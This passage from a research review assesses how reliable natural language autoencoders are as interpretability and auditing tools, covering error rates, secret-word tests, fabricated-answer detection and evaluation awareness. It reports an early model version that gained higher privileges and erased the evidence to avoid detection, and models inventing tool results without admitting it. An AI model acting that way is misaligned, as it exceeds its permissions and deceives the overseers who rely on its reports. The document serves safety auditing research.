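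Šekrst and Geld point out that in Anthropic's deletion experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed only claims about the text, so the experiment doesn't cover characterising clauses. Šekrst and Geld also think a measure of truth should penalise all false claims equally, whereas the reconstructor penalised those close to the subject less than unrelated ones.

Their point about evaluation awareness is stronger. Anthropic's three checks support the claim that some state differs between tests and ordinary work, but a state that encoded only "this prompt looks artificial" would also have passed them. The description of the state as a belief about being tested comes from the verbalizer.

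They interpret the odd-number experiment similarly. Changing "reward" to "penalty" altered Claude's choices, but Claude may have responded to the added vector much as it would if told in a prompt that even numbers carry a penalty. The state clearly affects the choice, but it remains open whether to call it a belief, a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards some answers.

The two October papers trace their conclusions to the same gap in training but differ in what they examine and how. Denamganaï measured how well the reconstructor separates true from false statements about a conversation, but did not test claims about the model's plans. Šekrst and Geld focus mainly on claims about plans, and offer an argument but no measurements.

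Denamganaï's result also weakens their proposal that auditors report identifying and characterising clauses in separate fields. They propose this because they think the reconstruction score can support the identifying clauses. If "trademark" and "copyright" score almost equally, the score supports the general subject of an identifying clause but not its details.

Another, more useful proposal of theirs is that auditors would routinely test characterising clauses the way Anthropic tested the rabbit and the mouse. If editing a clause doesn't move the reconstructed vector, the score doesn't support the clause, and the auditor marks it as unverified. If the vector does move, the auditor steers the model with the difference and checks whether its behaviour changes as the clause predicts.

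### How much of the text is wrong

In July, Dingeto (2026) had already run the first half of such a check on claims about the text, in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*. Dingeto changed each of 1,517 specific claims in the released Qwen NLA's explanations to a false alternative and measured whether the reconstruction got noticeably worse. It did for only about 2% of them. The test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time, but even if it detected specific claims at that rate, the true figure would be only 7% or 8%.

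Dingeto also found a likely reason why the verbalizer generates made-up details. A linear probe recovered specific facts only about one-third as well as it recovered the general subject, and many details in the explanations seem to be missing from the activation altogether. The warm start trains the verbalizer to write specific, confident text about every activation, even when the activation doesn't contain those details.

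Lek and colleagues made the broadest count of errors. They ran all four released NLAs, including the two in Neuronpedia's explorer, and had a DeepSeek model split the explanations into claims and check each against the source text. They measured usefulness separately by giving the same model only the explanation and asking it questions, such as which of ten passages came next.

| Released NLA | Claims without support or contradicted | Share of the text those claims take up | Right continuation chosen from ten |
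|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 98.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 96.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B (in the explorer) | 76.3% | 55.4% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (in the explorer) | 76.4% | 56.9% | 99.0% |

About three in four claims a visitor reads in the explorer therefore have no support in the text. Unsupported claims are not necessarily false, and they may include reasonable guesses about what comes next. The last column shows how an explanation can be mostly unsupported and still be informative.

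In one of their examples, the source says that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The Qwen explanation gives the real name as Kristopher Ellis, then the surname as "Scott Gellell", and finally the full name as Tracy Ellzell. The explanation is right that the source reveals someone's real name, and the odd spellings may preserve a trace of "Grizzell", but none of the names it gives is correct.

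Training made this worse in the small models. Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs on three models using Anthropic's recipe, and unsupported claims and badly written sentences both increased as reconstruction improved. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner likewise found that the share of plausible claims in their normally trained Qwen NLA fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training. Lek and colleagues found a similar share of supported claims, 7.4%, in the released Qwen NLA, although the two teams used different judges and scoring rules. In the NLA that started from falsehoods, the share of plausible claims rose from 0.08% to 0.7%, so training slightly improved accuracy when almost no claims were plausible at the start.

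Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly flat error rate for Claude. The difference could come from model size, training length or how each team counted claims, and no study has separated these factors.

Zhang and Turner point out that the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA has a lower FVE than their own (0.61 against 0.70), but its claims are correct far more often, so choosing between the two by FVE would mean picking the less accurate one. They also trained an NLA on only the last paragraph of Claude's descriptions, which covers the current token, and it still reached an FVE of 0.67.

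### Questions about the model and not the text

Auditors care less about names and quotations than about what the model knows or why it made a mistake, but the right answers to those questions are usually unknown. Bazzani and Mossing designed tests in which the answers are known in advance. They used Qwen3-8B and trained an NLA to read its layer 24.

In one set of tests, Bazzani and Mossing looked for things that Qwen3-8B picks up from a text but can't report well when asked. The texts were blog posts, passages from old books and English essays by native speakers of nine languages. They asked the model for the blogger's age group, the book's period or the essay writer's native language, using 32 wordings of each question. With almost every wording, the model answered more accurately from NLA explanations of several activations than from the text itself.

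This is good evidence against the idea that NLAs only repeat what a reader could get from the text. Li and colleagues had found that earlier verbalizers did no better than the text alone, but they used questions that a model could easily answer by reading. However, the verbalizer might recover a blog's topic and infer the author's age itself, so the original model may not have represented the age. Claude Opus 4.8 also did much better from the text alone than Qwen3-8B did with explanations, so auditors of stronger models would need harder questions.

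Another test measures whether a judge can tell from the NLA explanation which of two causes led to a model's mistake. Bazzani and Mossing give Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marks the correct answer, then one in which the square marks a wrong answer. When the model gets that last question wrong, they ask it again without the square. They attribute the mistake to the square if the model now answers correctly, and to a lack of knowledge if it gives the same wrong answer.

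Scores on this test improved early in training and then stopped improving, whatever Bazzani and Mossing changed. They suspect that activations carry little information about what the model would have done under other conditions. They cite a study by Adam Karvonen and three of the original NLA paper's authors, which found that several interpretability tools, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed the outcome* describes an independent experiment by jaisood with a similar result. So when an explanation mentions a hint, a threat or a suspected test, the model may well have registered it, but the explanation can't establish that the model would have acted differently without it.

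A third test checks whether the explanations reveal that a model has made up an answer. Bazzani and Mossing give Qwen3-8B a clerical task, such as checking the status of a record, with a broken tool that makes the task impossible. They keep the cases where the model reliably makes up an answer and doesn't admit it. The explanations sometimes contain phrases such as "mock license records". Honest transcripts trigger a false alarm only about 1% of the time, so a positive result is fairly informative. But results varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing didn't use this test to compare NLAs.

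Reasoning on maths problems has proved harder to read. In *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?* (June 2026), Hu and Greenblatt asked whether open-weight NLAs could show how a model solves a problem when it must answer without writing any steps. Their answer was "possibly, but definitely not reliably".

### Rewarding accuracy directly

Bazzani and Mossing also tried to reduce false claims. After 500 steps of normal training, they trained for 50 more with an extra reward from Claude Opus 4.8, which was given the source text and four continuations written by the model, and scored each explanation from 1 to 9 for accuracy.

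Bazzani and Mossing report that claims about the text became substantially more accurate, and they show the gain in a chart without stating its size in the paper's text. The NLA became worse at naming concepts that they had artificially added to the model's activations, but most other scores held up.

They kept this stage short because, in an earlier attempt that applied the reward throughout training, the verbalizer learned to avoid errors by saying less. For example, one passage announced a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The normal NLA wrongly placed the event at UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained with the accuracy reward throughout described an "academic event or presentation announcement" at a "likely university setting", which is harder to fault but less useful.

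The reward also covers only what the judge can check. Under the judge's instructions, claims about the model's inner state "earn nothing and cost nothing". An NLA trained this way may quote a document more faithfully but remain as unreliable as before about what the model intends, and readers may trust it more because it makes fewer obvious mistakes.

Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task instead. They show that the usual loss ignores some kinds of useful information. Let $\mu(z)$ be the average of all the activations that an explanation $z$ might describe, each rescaled to length 1. The best loss that any reconstructor can reach on average is then

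$$2 - 2\,\lVert \mu(z) \rVert$$

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The four directions average to zero, so the best loss is 2. The explanation "north or south" rules out half the possibilities, but those two directions also average to zero, so it doesn't lower the loss.

Their replacement, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the explanation and a noisy copy of the activation, from which it has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between north and east, the words "north or south" are now enough to identify north. The verbalizer's reward increases with how much its text helps the reconstructor, averaged over many noise levels.

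| Model | Unsupported claims, usual training | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The Flow-NLA explanations had fewer writing defects and were about as useful on average as before, but most of their claims still lacked support. The new reward doesn't check those claims either.

Dingeto argues for changing the target model. In small artificial settings, every NLA that Dingeto trained in the usual way developed some private code, in which the reconstructor relied on false wording. Rewarding the verbalizer for claims that affected reconstruction didn't help, because the verbalizer learned to merge and repackage its sentences. Denamganaï looked for a private code in the released Qwen NLA and mostly ruled it out, since rewriting an explanation in another model's words usually did little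 harm.

Dingeto trained the target model so that a simple probe could easily read chosen facts, and then used a probe to check the verbalizer. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, the probe ranked a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the special training. This gives an auditor a check that doesn't depend on the NLA. But someone has to choose the facts beforehand, and an auditor looking for an unknown motive can't choose them in advance.

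### More layers, and the cost of longer training

Bazzani and Mossing built an NLA that reads 28 layers at once, in response to the complaint that an NLA reads only one. They tested it on versions of Qwen3-8B that other researchers had trained to keep a secret word. For six of these versions, the normal NLA named the word more often when it read an early layer than the layer it had trained on. The multilayer NLA did better on those six and about as well or better on the other tests.

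They also gave the verbalizer a learned summary of activations from earlier tokens, which improved its estimates of when a book was written. With the short accuracy stage added, the combined version beat the normal NLA on most tests.

To reduce the work of reading long transcripts, the researchers tried averaging the activations over several consecutive tokens and explaining the average. This improved results for invented answers, where the signal is present throughout the invented passage, but worsened them for secret words, which show up mostly at the start of the assistant's turn. An auditor would have to know roughly how long a thought lasts before choosing how many tokens to average.

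More training did not always make the NLAs more accurate. Scores on every test rose sharply in the first 100 steps. After that, the NLAs kept getting better at naming secret words and artificially added concepts, stayed level on misleading hints and bloggers' ages, and got worse at describing how the model solved maths problems and at dating books. Reconstruction improved throughout.

Bazzani and Mossing think the verbalizer may replace information that helps an auditor with information that helps the reconstructor. According to Denamganaï's summary, Audrey Anurin found something similar in the open-weight NLAs, where reinforcement learning raised FVE but their success at revealing planted behaviours fell or fluctuated. Developers who stop training when FVE levels off may already have passed the best point for audits.

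### Comparing two models

Anurin also concluded that much of an NLA's reconstruction quality comes from common-sense summaries of the text. One way to test whether NLAs can do more is to control for the text. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez and colleagues give the same prompt to a model and an altered version of it, then subtract one activation from the other, which cancels out whatever both models represent in the same way. They then have the verbalizer explain the difference.

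They first checked that the verbalizers can handle this kind of arithmetic, in which the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" should be near "queen". Across about 30,000 such combinations, the explanations named the expected fourth word 80% to 87% of the time at the best token position, and hardly ever mentioned the subtracted word.

They then tested models with secret words, using prompts unrelated to the secret. The released NLAs recovered the word for most of these models, at least at some tokens. An NLA that mostly summarised its text could not have done this. As a check, the researchers counted how often each secret word appeared in explanations of the other models. Most words were rare there, but "book" appeared almost everywhere, so finding it was little evidence that it was a model's secret word.

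Extra training on activation differences helped one of the two NLAs tested. On seven models not used in training, the share of the Qwen NLA's explanations that named the secret word rose from 9% to 36%. For the Gemma 3 12B NLA, the share rose only from 6% to 10%.

A broader kind of change was harder to identify. The researchers used three versions of Qwen that others had made misbehave more generally by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. An AI agent had to work out the purpose of each version's training, and a grader scored its answers from 1 to 5.

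| What the agent could use | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens, an existing method for comparing models | 3.55 |
| Activation oracle | 3.18 |
| NLA | 2.67 |
| Up to five prompts to the models, with no access to activations | 1.80 |

The NLA did worse partly because nearly every explanation opened with a label such as "Blog-style article tone", and the agent mistook these repeated labels for the main finding. This undermines Anthropic's advice to trust recurring themes, because the verbalizer's stylistic patterns recur more than anything else. An auditor can partly correct for this by also reading explanations of unrelated text and discounting whatever appears in both.

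The study also found that one NLA does not always work across several versions of a model. The Qwen and Gemma NLAs worked about as well on lightly altered versions as on the originals. But the Llama NLA's FVE fell by 0.31 on prompts about the secret, and the Qwen NLA was unusable on a version with heavy further training on code.

### What auditors can rely on

Anthropic continued to use NLAs while these studies appeared. Bazzani and Mossing report that researchers used them during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 to find cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader that appeared in neither the prompt nor its answer. They also describe an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that devised a way to gain higher privileges and then removed the evidence. The NLA explanations described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection, and parts of the exploit as designed to look innocent.

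The model's actions can show that it removed the evidence, but an explanation of why it did so is the kind of characterising claim that worries Šekrst and Geld. None of the later studies measured how often NLAs get such claims right in a production model. Šekrst and Geld suggest reporting the error rate for checkable claims next to every explanation and treating it as the minimum error rate for claims that nobody can check. That is a sensible precaution, though the actual error rate for uncheckable claims could be higher or lower.

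The evidence supports using explanations to learn what a passage is broadly about, to notice a theme that is absent from comparable text, and to decide what to investigate next. The cases involving secret words and invented records show that an explanation can reveal something a model doesn't say. The evidence does not support quoting a name or number from an explanation, treating one sentence as a statement of the model's motive, or ruling out a problem with a model because the explanations mention nothing suspicious.
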